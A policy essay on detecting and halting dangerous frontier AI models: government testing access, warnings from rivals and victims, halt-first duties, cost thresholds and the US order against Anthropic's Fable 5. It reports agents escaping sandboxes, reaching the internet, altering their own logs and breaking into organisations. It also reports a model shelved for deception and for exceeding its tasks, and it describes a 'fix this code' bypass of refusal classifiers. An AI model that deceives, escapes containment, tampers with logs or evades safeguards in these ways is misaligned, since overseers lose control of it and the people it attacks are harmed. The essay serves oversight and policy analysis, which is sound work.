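Government AI testing institutes depend largely on developers' consent for access to models. The UK government set up its institute in 2023 without giving it legal power to demand a model. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gets access through agreements with developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new ones in May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed theirs in 2024, and MeriTalk reports that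 CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. The new agreements let CAISI test models before and after release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Developers may also supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers see capabilities that the safeguards would otherwise block.

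An executive order in June added a 30-day review window for the models most capable of cyberattacks. The review is voluntary and gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). In August the White House completed a framework for the review's tests, which covers hacking (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026). A tester looking for hacking skills might not notice that a model hides its reasoning.

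The framework was still secret a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, which suggests developers may find it hard to refuse. Conner also asks whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the UK institute, one of the few bodies that can independently warn a government, could lose early access to American models and have much less to test.

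These reviews can also start too late, because they are tied to a model's release. A review that began 30 days before the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview would have missed the first 12 days of its six weeks of internal use. For GPT-4, it would have missed about five months of internal use. Mills reports that people at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. A model that isn't meant for release might never trigger a review.

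A testing body may also hesitate to recommend halting a model if it needs the developer's goodwill to see the next one, especially if its own government wants the industry to grow. A legal right of access would remove the dependence on goodwill but not the pressure from government.

### Victims, customers and rivals

A victim can see what a model did to its systems, sometimes before the developer does, as Hugging Face did. But victims often cannot tell whose model it was, and many notice nothing, like two of the three organisations Anthropic's models broke into. The State Department apparently did not know that a model had sent it visa applications until the company told it.

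Victims also have interests that can bias what they report. A company with weak security may prefer to say its attacker was an unstoppable AI, or may keep quiet to avoid alarming customers, so its server logs are more reliable evidence than its press release.

The official channels for outsiders are not designed for urgent warnings. California lets members of the public report a critical safety incident, but the state has to review only the reports that come from developers. In the EU, companies that build products on a general-purpose model can complain if its developer breaks the rules, including the duty to report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) requires them to identify themselves and give reasons, and it covers only models on the EU market. Anyone else can use the Commission's *AI Act Complaint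 Tool*, but it excludes complaints about the rules for general-purpose models. Calling the police is a better option than these channels for the victim of an ongoing cyberattack.

Rival developers are better placed to understand what they find because they employ people who know how frontier models fail. They can test a competitor's public model as soon as it comes out, but they also gain customers if the government halts that model. The order that Anthropic received in June 2026 followed a warning from Amazon, which trains its own models.

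Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a danger after a warning, shows how much a motive can matter. Suppose officials think there is a 5% chance that a model is seriously dangerous. A rival would complain 90% of the time if the danger were real, but also 30% of the time if it were not:

*0.05 × 0.90 / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.30) = 14%*

Now suppose a victim notices only half of all real dangers but raises a false alarm 1% of the time. Its warning increases the probability of real danger to 72%. The rival notices more real dangers, but the victim's warning is stronger evidence because the victim rarely raises false alarms.

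Officials can check a rival developer's warning themselves. If the rival hands over the exact prompts and settings, a government tester can repeat the experiment, perhaps within hours. A reproducible result is good evidence whatever the rival's motive for reporting it. The tester should also check whether other models have the same problem, since the rival's own model may.

### Researchers who search public data

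Outsiders can also look for AI systems that have slipped out of control by using public data, much as open-source investigators track weapons or sanctioned ships. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, interviewed 14 experts and identified 12 kinds of trace that such a system might leave. They give priority to three methods:

- collecting conversations that users have shared publicly and searching them for deception or scheming
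- checking records of internet addresses, security certificates and hosting for signs that a system has made unexpected connections or copied itself
- comparing what a system tells its operators with what it actually does

Collecting conversations that users share already works to some extent. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a UK think tank, has documented hundreds of incidents this way, though users can stage or edit a conversation before sharing it. Spotting unexpected connections or copying is harder. Bollinger and colleagues rate the chance of doing so as low for outsiders and high for someone with a regulator's access.

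The most promising way to detect an escaped AI agent may be to watch traffic to the few cloud companies that run frontier models. An agent that relies on one of these models has to contact one of these companies every time it reasons. But the cloud companies hold most of this information, and they are not the organisations now looking for AI safety risks. An agent running entirely on its own hardware would also leave much less evidence to find.

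The paper presents public data as a complement to other sources. Public data cannot reveal a loss of control in real time or with high confidence, and many of the most informative records, such as a developer's internal logs, are private. When the paper appeared in June 2026, nobody had tested its methods on a confirmed case.

OpenAI's agents edited the German wiki in public view for at least a month, but outsiders did not find the edits until late August, three months after the first one. That was far too late for an emergency halt.

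Public researchers have less to gain from a halt than a rival developer does, but a dramatic finding can bring them attention and funding. Their evidence is usually easy to check because anyone can look at it. Bollinger and colleagues want this work funded from outside the AI industry, so that the people watching developers do not depend on those developers for money.

### Dangers that stay inside the company

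When a model misbehaves only on its developer's computers, victims, customers and rivals have little or nothing to report. Public data won't contain any sign of it until an agent reaches the internet, and traffic to outside AI services won't reveal an agent whose reasoning happens on the developer's machines. A cloud company that rents those machines to the developer might notice unusual network connections, but it may not know what the developer is running or have any duty to look.

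The remaining sources of warning are employees and, if the developer gives them the model, government testers. Testers could see more if their agreements gave them access when internal use begins, or when a model reaches a set capability, instead of shortly before release. Even then, they would see only how the model behaves in their tests, and might miss what it does in the company's daily work.

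Whether any employee speaks up depends partly on how many people know. If 20 people know of a danger and each has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If the company confines the knowledge to three people, the chance falls to 14%. The first figure is probably too high, because colleagues with the same shares and contracts tend to stay silent for the same reasons. A developer that restricts information therefore makes a warning less likely, even when it has good security reasons for doing so.

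An employee who decides to speak needs someone to call. The emergency office that takes developers' notifications could take employees' calls on the same line, with protection for contractors and outside evaluators as well as staff. That protection should cover anyone who reports in good faith that an agent has crossed a listed boundary, so that an engineer who sees agents on the open internet does not have to work out whether 50 people might die before reporting it.

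## Should developers halt first and report afterwards?

Whoever sends a warning, the official who receives it still has to assess it and obtain an order while the model keeps running. A developer that halts first and reports afterwards avoids this delay. Developers are mostly free to do this already, so permitting it is much easier than requiring it.

### A developer may already stop its own model

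A developer can generally stop a training run, cancel a test or cut off its staff's access to a model without anyone's permission. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, and that Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks. OpenAI also withdrew a model from internal use after it kept probing its sandbox (an isolated test environment) for ways out during a limited trial with staff. According to IT Brief, the company added tests based on what had gone wrong and rebuilt part of its monitoring before restoring the model with restrictions.

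Stopping a public service raises more legal questions. Customers' contracts may promise a certain level of service, and a developer that breaks that promise could owe refunds or damages. Developers commonly reserve the right to suspend access for security reasons, but a customer could still argue that a particular danger did not justify the suspension.

### What holds it back

Money is the most obvious obstacle to halting. In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett expected that a pause could cost a developer millions or even billions of dollars in revenue, weaken its market position and bring bad publicity. Business customers may have no substitute ready, and some who find one will not come back.

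Rivals may also continue development if one developer halts. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) quotes a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several laboratories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's safety policy let the company adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

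How much a rival gains depends on how long the halt lasts. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) cites METR's finding that the length of software task AI can complete doubles roughly every four months. On that trend, the length of task a rival's models can handle would grow by less than 2% during a three-day halt and nearly triple during a six-month one. Competition is therefore a poor reason to refuse a halt of a few days, though it is a serious reason not to pause alone for six months.

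The people who see the danger may also lack the authority to act on it. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject its recommendations, subject to oversight by a board committee.

### Pausing together

Alaga and Schuett proposed that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities should stop developing and deploying that model and similar ones. Other developers would hear of the result and do the same. After an investigation, developers would resume work once the models met a safety threshold. The table shows the four versions of this scheme that they proposed.

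| Version | What makes developers pause | Who decides when to restart | Risk under US competition law, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Each developer | Little |
| Pausing agreement | A contract between the developers | The developers together | High |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer's contract with the same auditor | The auditor | Lower, but one firm's failed test still limits another firm's output |
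| Legal requirement | A law and a regulator | The regulator | Largely none |

Alaga and Schuett thought the auditor version came closest to being both useful and achievable. But if developers used different auditors, a developer that had fallen behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up.

US law treats most agreements between competitors to limit output as illegal, whatever their purpose. In Marketplace's *You realized the AI you're creating may be dangerous. Now what?* (2023), Schuett said that a pausing agreement between laboratories was "probably just illegal". Felstead points out that safety may not work as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. The features that would make a pause effective, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties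 for leaving, would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

The question soon came up in a lawsuit. The heads of three rival companies publicly agreed with Amodei's September essay calling for slower development. Six days later, paying customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, over what they called an illegal agreement. According to Huamani, the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations, and Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one.

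The administration has shown little interest in an antitrust waiver, and called large AI companies' request for an exemption "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the FTC's chair doubted the sincerity of companies seeking both safety rules and exemptions. Most of the competition experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance, such as letters giving the Justice Department's view of a plan in advance. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have several lawful ways to do joint safety work.

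Competition law matters less for an emergency halt than for a long pause, because a developer can stop its own model without agreeing with competitors to limit output. It can then report the danger to a government office, which warns the other developers, and each decides for itself what to do.

### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI has shown that a developer will sometimes give up a product on its own judgement. On 28 September 2026 it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the assigned task without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had expected the model to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help (Gangwar,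 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Greater autonomy would have given the model more opportunities to exceed its instructions before anyone noticed.

The decision had a commercial cost. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that it came the day before OpenAI's conference for software developers, and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one making it, because competitors under the same pressure may choose differently.

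Withholding a model is much easier than halting one that is running. No customers depended on GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI did not have to find and shut down copies in the middle of their work. The company could study the test results without the model harming customers in the meantime. It also kept the base model, from which it planned to make later versions, and released one of these, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

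Meanwhile, the earlier GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale. On the day OpenAI confirmed its decision, the UK's AI Security Institute published tests in which GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks more often than previous OpenAI models. The tests were simulations, and the model often seemed to detect this. Still, withdrawing a model that people were paying for would have been a harder test of OpenAI's willingness to stop.

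Eight days earlier, on 20 September, an OpenAI model in training found a gap in the network's filters and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a research question. Staff saw the alert within 18 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). A rule permitting or requiring a halt would have made no difference, because OpenAI already wanted to stop the model and had the legal right to, but regular shutdown drills might have helped.

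### When is a halt worth its cost?

Suppose a developer suspects that its model is doing serious harm, and the government needs *T* hours to decide what to do. The danger is real with probability *p*. If it is real, the model does *H* dollars of harm for every hour it runs. Stopping it costs *C* dollars an hour in lost services and delayed work. Halting for the whole wait is worthwhile if

*p × H × T > C × T*

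The length of the wait appears on both sides and cancels out, which leaves

*p > C / H*

If *H* is $100 million and *C* is $2 million, society should want the model stopped as soon as the chance of real danger exceeds 2%.

The developer bears only part of each amount. Call its share of the harm *a* and its share of the cost of halting *b*. A developer that considers only its own losses halts if

*p > bC / (aH)*

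With *a* at 5% and *b* at 50%, its threshold is 20%, ten times society's.

At a 10% chance of danger, such a developer keeps the model running because it expects to lose $500,000 an hour from its share of the harm, compared with $1 million an hour from a halt. For society as a whole, a halt would cost $2 million an hour and avoid $10 million an hour in expected harm. In the first section's example, officials needed 42 hours to assess the danger and issue an order. The expected net loss over that time is $336 million. A longer wait makes the developer's choice more expensive for everyone else but does not change the probability at which a halt becomes worthwhile.

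This is no longer true if the harm accelerates, as it might when an agent uses each system it enters to attack the next. The table compares steady harm with harm that starts at $100 million an hour and doubles every 12 hours.

| Wait for a government decision | Society's threshold, steady harm | Developer's threshold, steady harm | Society's threshold, doubling harm | Developer's threshold, doubling harm |
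|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 2% | 20% | 1.7% | 17% |
| 24 hours | 2% | 20% | 0.9% | 9% |
| 48 hours | 2% | 20% | 0.4% | 4% |

When harm is irreversible, a longer wait for officials to decide can lower society's threshold for halting. Suppose a dangerous agent needs ten hours to copy its weights to machines the developer doesn't control, and the copy would cause $20 billion of damage. If officials can decide within eight hours, the threshold stays at 2%, because they can still prevent the copying. If they need 42 hours, the damage at stake rises to $24.2 billion and the threshold falls to 0.35%.

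The developer's threshold falls less because the company cannot lose more than it owns. If it could pay at most $500 million before going bankrupt, its threshold for halting would be 8.4%, or 24 times society's. The developer's interests are therefore likely to differ most from everyone else's in the largest disasters.

Nobody can estimate *p* to a fraction of a percent, and all of these amounts are invented. The ratio *b/a* is more useful because it shows whether a developer is likely to halt too late or too early. Heavier liability raises *a* and brings the two thresholds closer. The ratio can also fall below one. If customers bear most of the cost of an outage, leaving the developer with 10% (*b*), and the developer would bear 20% of the harm (*a*), it halts at a 1% chance of danger, which is too early.

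### When to leave the decision to the party that knows more

Even though a developer's threshold for halting is often too high, letting it decide can work out better than having officials ask what it knows and decide for themselves. Dessein (2002) showed why in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*. A better-informed party that knows its advice will influence the decision has a reason to slant it. The decision-maker knows this and discounts the advice, so useful information is lost.

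Suppose the right restriction on a model is a number between 0 (none) and 100 (a complete halt), with every value equally likely. The developer knows the number but always prefers a restriction ten points weaker. The damage from a wrong decision equals the square of the error.

- If the developer decides, the error is always 10 and the damage is 100.
- If officials ask the developer and then decide, the developer can credibly tell them only whether the number is above or below 70. They choose 85 or 35, and the average damage is 308.
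- If officials decide without asking, they choose 50, and the average damage is 833.

Leaving the decision to the developer is best unless its preference differs from society's by more than about 29 points, in which case officials do better by guessing. Dessein concludes more generally that the less informed party should delegate unless the two sides' interests conflict too much relative to that party's uncertainty.

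Dessein's model assumes that officials cannot check what the developer tells them. An examiner with access to the logs weakens the case for delegation because the examiner's evidence is harder to slant. Delay strengthens the case, because in an emergency the AI system keeps running while officials ask questions, whereas the decision-makers in Dessein's model lose nothing by asking.

Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually makes the less informed party worse off, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. A government's power to stop a model against its developer's wishes is such a veto. If the model could cause far more damage than the developer could pay for, the conflict may well be extreme enough to justify the veto.

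A government can let a developer halt a model on its own without also letting it decide alone to keep the model running. Suppose a developer halts only when it puts the chance of danger at 20% or more. If it halts, officials can be fairly sure that the danger justified it, because the developer had so much to lose by halting. If it keeps the model running, they learn only that it puts the chance below 20%, which could still mean 15%. It therefore makes sense to let either the developer or the government halt a model alone.

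This arrangement also covers cases where the government is less cautious than the developer. In September 2026, OpenAI paused its training a second time, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for a slowdown. President Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). A developer that needed official approval to halt might not have received it.

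### Halt-first rules in other fields

Several industries already let people act on a danger before they consult the state. The table compares four such rules.

| | US nuclear reactors | EU clinical trials | US offshore oil and gas | High-risk AI systems in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rule** | 10 CFR 50.54(x) | Regulation 536/2014, Article 54 | 30 CFR 250.1930 | AI Act, Article 20 |
| **Permission or duty** | Permission to depart from the licence | Duty to take urgent safety measures | Authority and responsibility to stop work | Duty to correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system |
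| **Trigger** | An emergency in which the public needs immediate protection and the licence allows no adequate alternative that is immediately apparent | An unexpected event likely to seriously affect the balance of benefit and risk | Imminent risk of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm | The provider considers, or has reason to consider, that the system breaks the Act |
| **Who decides** | At least a licensed senior operator | The trial's sponsor and the investigator | Any worker | The provider |
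| **Report to the state** | Within an hour, under a separate rule | Within seven days | Not part of this rule | Immediately, if the system presents a risk |
| **Restart** | Not covered | Authorities must approve it if the trial halted because the balance of benefit and risk had changed | The person with ultimate authority on the facility decides and records the decision in writing | Not covered |

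The nuclear rule protects operators if they have to break the terms of their licence to keep the public safe, and it lets a senior operator on shift approve the action without waiting for managers or lawyers. It does not require operators to stop anything. The closest equivalent for AI would let an on-call engineer shut down a model even if that broke a customer's contract.

A separate nuclear rule, 10 CFR 50.36, does require operators to halt first. If a reactor exceeds a safety limit, such as a maximum pressure, the operator must shut it down, notify the NRC and investigate, and may not restart it without NRC authorisation. As with the emergency declarations described earlier, this duty works because the regulator has approved the limits in advance.

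Offshore workers have the broadest authority to stop work, but having that authority does not ensure that they use it. Companies on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig already had stop-work policies in April 2010, but the crew explained away abnormal pressure readings, and an explosion a few hours later killed 11 people. The US government afterwards required stop-work authority, along with training and protection from reprisals. OpenAI's on-call staff in June 2026 similarly seem to have lacked a reason to stop the test more than the power to do so.

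Article 20 is the only one of these rules written for AI, but it fits frontier models poorly. It covers systems for particular high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, and not general-purpose models as such. The duty arises only when a system breaches the Act, so it would not cover a dangerous model that complied. It also does not apply yet. Alaga and Schuett's version with a legal requirement is closer to the nuclear safety limits. Under it, a developer whose model failed a test would have to pause and notify a regulator immediately, and the regulator would decide when work could resume.

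### Designing a duty for AI

A workable duty might start with the developer's own training, testing and internal use. If an agent crossed a listed boundary, for example by reaching the internet from an environment that should have been closed, the developer would have to stop the run at once, preserve the records and then report. This duty would have applied in late May 2026, when an OpenAI team noticed that agents in training had reached the open internet, a month before the alert that on-call staff handled in June.

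Most halts would probably turn out to be unnecessary. In the earlier example of an office sorting reports, only 18% of the urgent flags were real. But with the amounts used above, halting is worth the cost if at least 2% of alarms are real. If a halt stops a developer's entire business and costs $50 million an hour, that threshold rises to 50%.

Partial halts avoid much of this cost. Suppose that cutting off a model's internet access prevents 80% of the possible harm for 10% of the cost of a full halt. The partial halt is then worthwhile if the chance of danger is above 0.25%. Extending it to a full halt prevents only the remaining 20% of the harm and adds the other 90% of the cost, so that step is worthwhile only if the chance is above 9%. A developer with the same shares of harm and cost as before would cut the connection at a 2.5% chance of danger but would not stop the model completely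 until the chance reached 90%. A duty could therefore require a partial halt automatically and leave the full halt to a judgement that officials can override.

OpenAI responded similarly to the Hugging Face break-in. TechSpot reported in August that the company had paused research that let frontier models run code or use the internet. Some of this work resumed under tighter controls, but much of the work with Astra had to wait for stronger isolation, better logging and simulated attacks. OpenAI also paused internal activities that did not meet its stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

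False alarms also do harm that these thresholds leave out. Engineers whose work keeps stopping for no good reason may start to ignore the alarms or make the monitors less sensitive. The list of boundaries should therefore be short, and developers should review it when one item produces mostly false alarms.

Halting a service could harm people who depend on it. A hospital that uses a model to help read scans, for example, could lose it in the middle of a shift. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping an older model ready to take over and by agreeing on outage plans with critical customers in advance, but some customers will still suffer. Far fewer outsiders depend on an internal test. This is a good reason to exclude publicly available services from the automatic duty to halt at first, unless the service itself is doing the harm.

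Shutting down an agent can erase evidence of what it was trying to do, including temporary files and half-finished work in its computer's memory. Developers can often avoid this by freezing the machine and copying its contents. They also need to keep logs where agents cannot change them, since some of OpenAI's agents tried to alter theirs in July. The EU AI Act has a useful rule for serious incidents involving high-risk systems: the provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect the investigation.

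Investigators would sometimes learn more by watching the agent continue. Letting it run is reasonable if they have moved it to a sealed copy of its environment, but not if it is still on somebody else's servers.

A law that copied the formula and required a halt whenever the developer believes that *p* exceeds 2% would be nearly impossible to enforce, because officials cannot observe what a company believed on a particular night. They can check events that leave records, such as a connection to an outside address, the use of a password that nobody issued to the agent, or a monitor that stopped sending data. A cloud company or an embedded assessor could keep a second copy of those records.

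Time limits are also easy to check. Nolan describes a new OpenAI system that alerts safety staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and pauses the model automatically if they cannot resolve the alert in that time. A law could adopt the same rule, but it would have to define "resolve". OpenAI might have counted the alert of 27 June as resolved once its responders advised that the test could continue. If an agent has crossed a listed boundary, its run should stay paused until the developer has closed the gap, even if staff think they understand what happened.

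A developer could still avoid a duty based on alerts by making its monitors less sensitive. It would have more reason to do so than under a reporting duty alone, since every alert could stop its work. Outsiders therefore need to test the monitors, as METR did at Anthropic. OpenAI has written that safeguards must operate as fast as the agents. An inspector could test a developer's speed by setting off a harmless alert without notice and timing the shutdown.

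### Protecting people who halt in good faith

A developer that halts a model and turns out to be wrong about the danger may face claims from customers and shareholders. The law could bar those claims if the developer had recorded evidence of a danger at the time, limited the halt to what the evidence justified, and reported the halt promptly. It should not bar claims by people the model had already harmed.

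The same protection should cover the engineer who orders a halt. The offshore rule gives workers the authority to stop work "without fear of reprisal" and requires anyone who receives the instruction to comply immediately. A similar rule at an AI company would let one person on the night shift stop a test that dozens of colleagues had spent weeks preparing.

Protecting developers that halt could encourage some to do so for reasons other than safety. A developer might call an unprofitable service dangerous to get out of its contracts, or halt before a deadline it was about to miss. The requirement to record and report evidence would expose some of these cases, because officials could check the developer's stated reason for halting against the logs.

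### Who decides when to restart?

Requiring official approval for every restart could make developers reluctant to halt at all. Suppose a developer needs 12 hours to fix a problem and the regulator then takes five days to approve the restart. The halt prevents harm only during the first 12 hours but costs money for 132 hours, 11 times as long. In the original example of steady harm, society's threshold rises from 2% to 22% and the developer's rises from 20% to 220%, so the developer would never halt voluntarily. If the regulator had to answer within 12 hours, the thresholds would be 4% and 40%.

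Letting the developer decide every restart is also risky. After a two-day halt in early July 2026, OpenAI resumed testing, and agents were back on the internet by the next day. It set itself a stricter condition in September. TechSpot reports that the company would resume work only after checking its fixes and running more simulated attacks, and that it would train a replacement for the model involved from scratch.

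After a small halt, the developer may only need to repeat the escape attempt, show that it now fails, and send the result to the regulator before restarting. If the halt follows harm to outsiders, an examiner or assessor should give a second opinion within a deadline of hours. If the deadline passes without an answer, the developer could restart with the model's internet access still cut off, so that a slow review doesn't stop all of the developer's work.

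## What happens when a government orders a halt on evidence the developer has not seen?

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The US government had never restricted a frontier model in this way. Anthropic complained that officials had not told it what the danger was.

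### From launch to shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), only the most skilled human experts can match the model at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking.

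Anthropic had notified the government several times that it planned to release Fable 5 on 9 June, and nobody objected, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic also says it worked with the US government and others to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way around those safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that day. It is unclear whether the government had asked Amazon to test the model.

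| Time (US Eastern) | Event | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 | Undisputed |
| 11 June | Jassy tells Bessent about the bypass | Sources familiar with Amazon |
| Evening of 11 June to morning of 12 June | At least five other companies call senior officials | Unnamed sources |
| Early on 12 June | Officials spend hours asking Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 | A US official |
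| 12 June, 1 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down | A source at Anthropic |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | The Commerce Department's letter arrives | Anthropic |
| 12 June, about 10 pm | Both models are offline | Press reports |

The government went from warning to order in about a day, and Anthropic complied in under five hours. In the first section's invented example, officials needed 42 hours to assess a report and issue an order.

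Anthropic trained a classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models returned the next day.

### Two accounts of the same Friday

The two sides agree on more than their public statements suggest. Both describe calls in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the bypass was minor. According to David Sacks, a White House adviser, officials had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Amodei refused, and the administration then acted reluctantly (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Other officials called the order a last resort.

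The government and Anthropic disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. An official described hours of talks early on Friday, while Anthropic's side says the 90-minute ultimatum was the first it heard of a national security threat. Both accounts could be true if the morning's calls were about a bypass that nobody called a national security threat until the afternoon.

Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details and that officials had offered only "verbal evidence" of one narrow bypass. Anthropic had a report that it believed was the basis for the order, but it had no confirmation that officials were relying on that report and did not know what other evidence they had.

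*White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials also suspected a China-linked group of gaining access to Mythos. Anthropic said the White House never raised this in their conversations about the order. If the suspicion influenced the order, Anthropic spent Friday defending its safeguards while officials were also worried about who was using the model.

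### What the Amazon report showed

Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security firm Luta Security, who appears to have been the only outside expert to read it. She describes it in the firm's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. It refused to review the code for security issues but complied when they asked it to "fix this code". They then used several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts that test the repairs.

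Moussouris concluded that this was ordinary defensive work and that nobody could remove the ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs. But a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, and Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’* that an attacker could use the same process to look for weaknesses.

About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order. They argued that other models, including Chinese ones, could already do similar work. Their view is good evidence about what other models can do, but weaker evidence about the report, which they apparently had not read.

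In later tests, Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, a detail missing from Anthropic's first statement. Every other model Anthropic tried could write such code too, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but anyone with the report could check it because the other models were publicly available.

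The government's best argument, which does not depend on these particular flaws, is that if a three-word request got past the safeguards within days of the launch, a more determined person might find a way to the model's full hacking ability. Anthropic answered that testers had spent thousands of hours looking for a bypass that would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities and had not found one. It also reports that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

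Based on the public evidence, Anthropic seems to have been right that the report revealed little new danger. The order may still have been reasonable, since officials may have had evidence they did not publish.

### Why advance notice did not help

Anthropic's notice gave officials time to examine Fable 5, but nothing required them to reach a conclusion. Their silence could have meant that they thought the model was safe, that they had not finished testing it, or that nobody had taken responsibility for deciding.

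Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials had also approved a list of 111 organisations that could use Mythos, then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of links to China. If the Post is right, part of the government had serious objections while Anthropic was treating the lack of a reply as consent.

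Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). If officials had made that evaluation before 9 June, it did not lead them to object to the release. If they made it after Jassy's call, they had about a day to do it.

A simple remedy would be to require officials to answer every advance notice in writing. They could object and give reasons, say they have no objection, or admit they have not assessed the model. The last answer would at least stop a developer from mistaking silence for approval.

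The number of companies that called may have made the case look stronger than it was. In the earlier example, one complaint from a rival raised the chance of serious danger from 5% to 14%. Six such complaints would raise it to 97% if each were based on a separate finding, but would leave it at 14% if they all repeated the same one. Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential bypass. Officials could have checked whether the callers had separate findings by asking each company whether its own staff had run a test.

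Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the episode could also discourage developers from being transparent with the government about future models. A developer has more to lose by reporting bad news if it expects a 90-minute ultimatum in response.

### What a government may know that a developer does not

Intelligence agencies can learn who is using a model, or trying to steal it, by watching foreign groups. A developer sees only an account, which may have a false name and an American address.

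Officials may also hear from several developers. If three companies each report a few odd requests, none of them may see a reason to act, but an office that reads all three reports could recognise that the requests come from a single attacker. It could also notice that two developers use the same testing contractor, whose network has a security flaw.

A government also knows its own weak points. Anthropic described the flaws in the Amazon demonstration as minor and previously known. That is reassuring if everyone has fixed them, but an official might know that a military system or a power station still runs the unpatched software. No public evidence suggests this was true in June, but such knowledge could lead a developer and a government to read the same report and disagree in good faith about the danger.

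Officials often have good reasons to keep the evidence behind a halt secret. Disclosing it could expose an informant, warn a suspect or reveal a security flaw that has not been fixed. But a developer can often act on a request without knowing the reason for it. Officials could have asked Anthropic to search three days of Fable 5 records for accounts with certain features, without explaining where the description came from. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days, so the records should still have existed. A search could have supported or weakened part of the suspicion about Chinese access, perhaps within hours.

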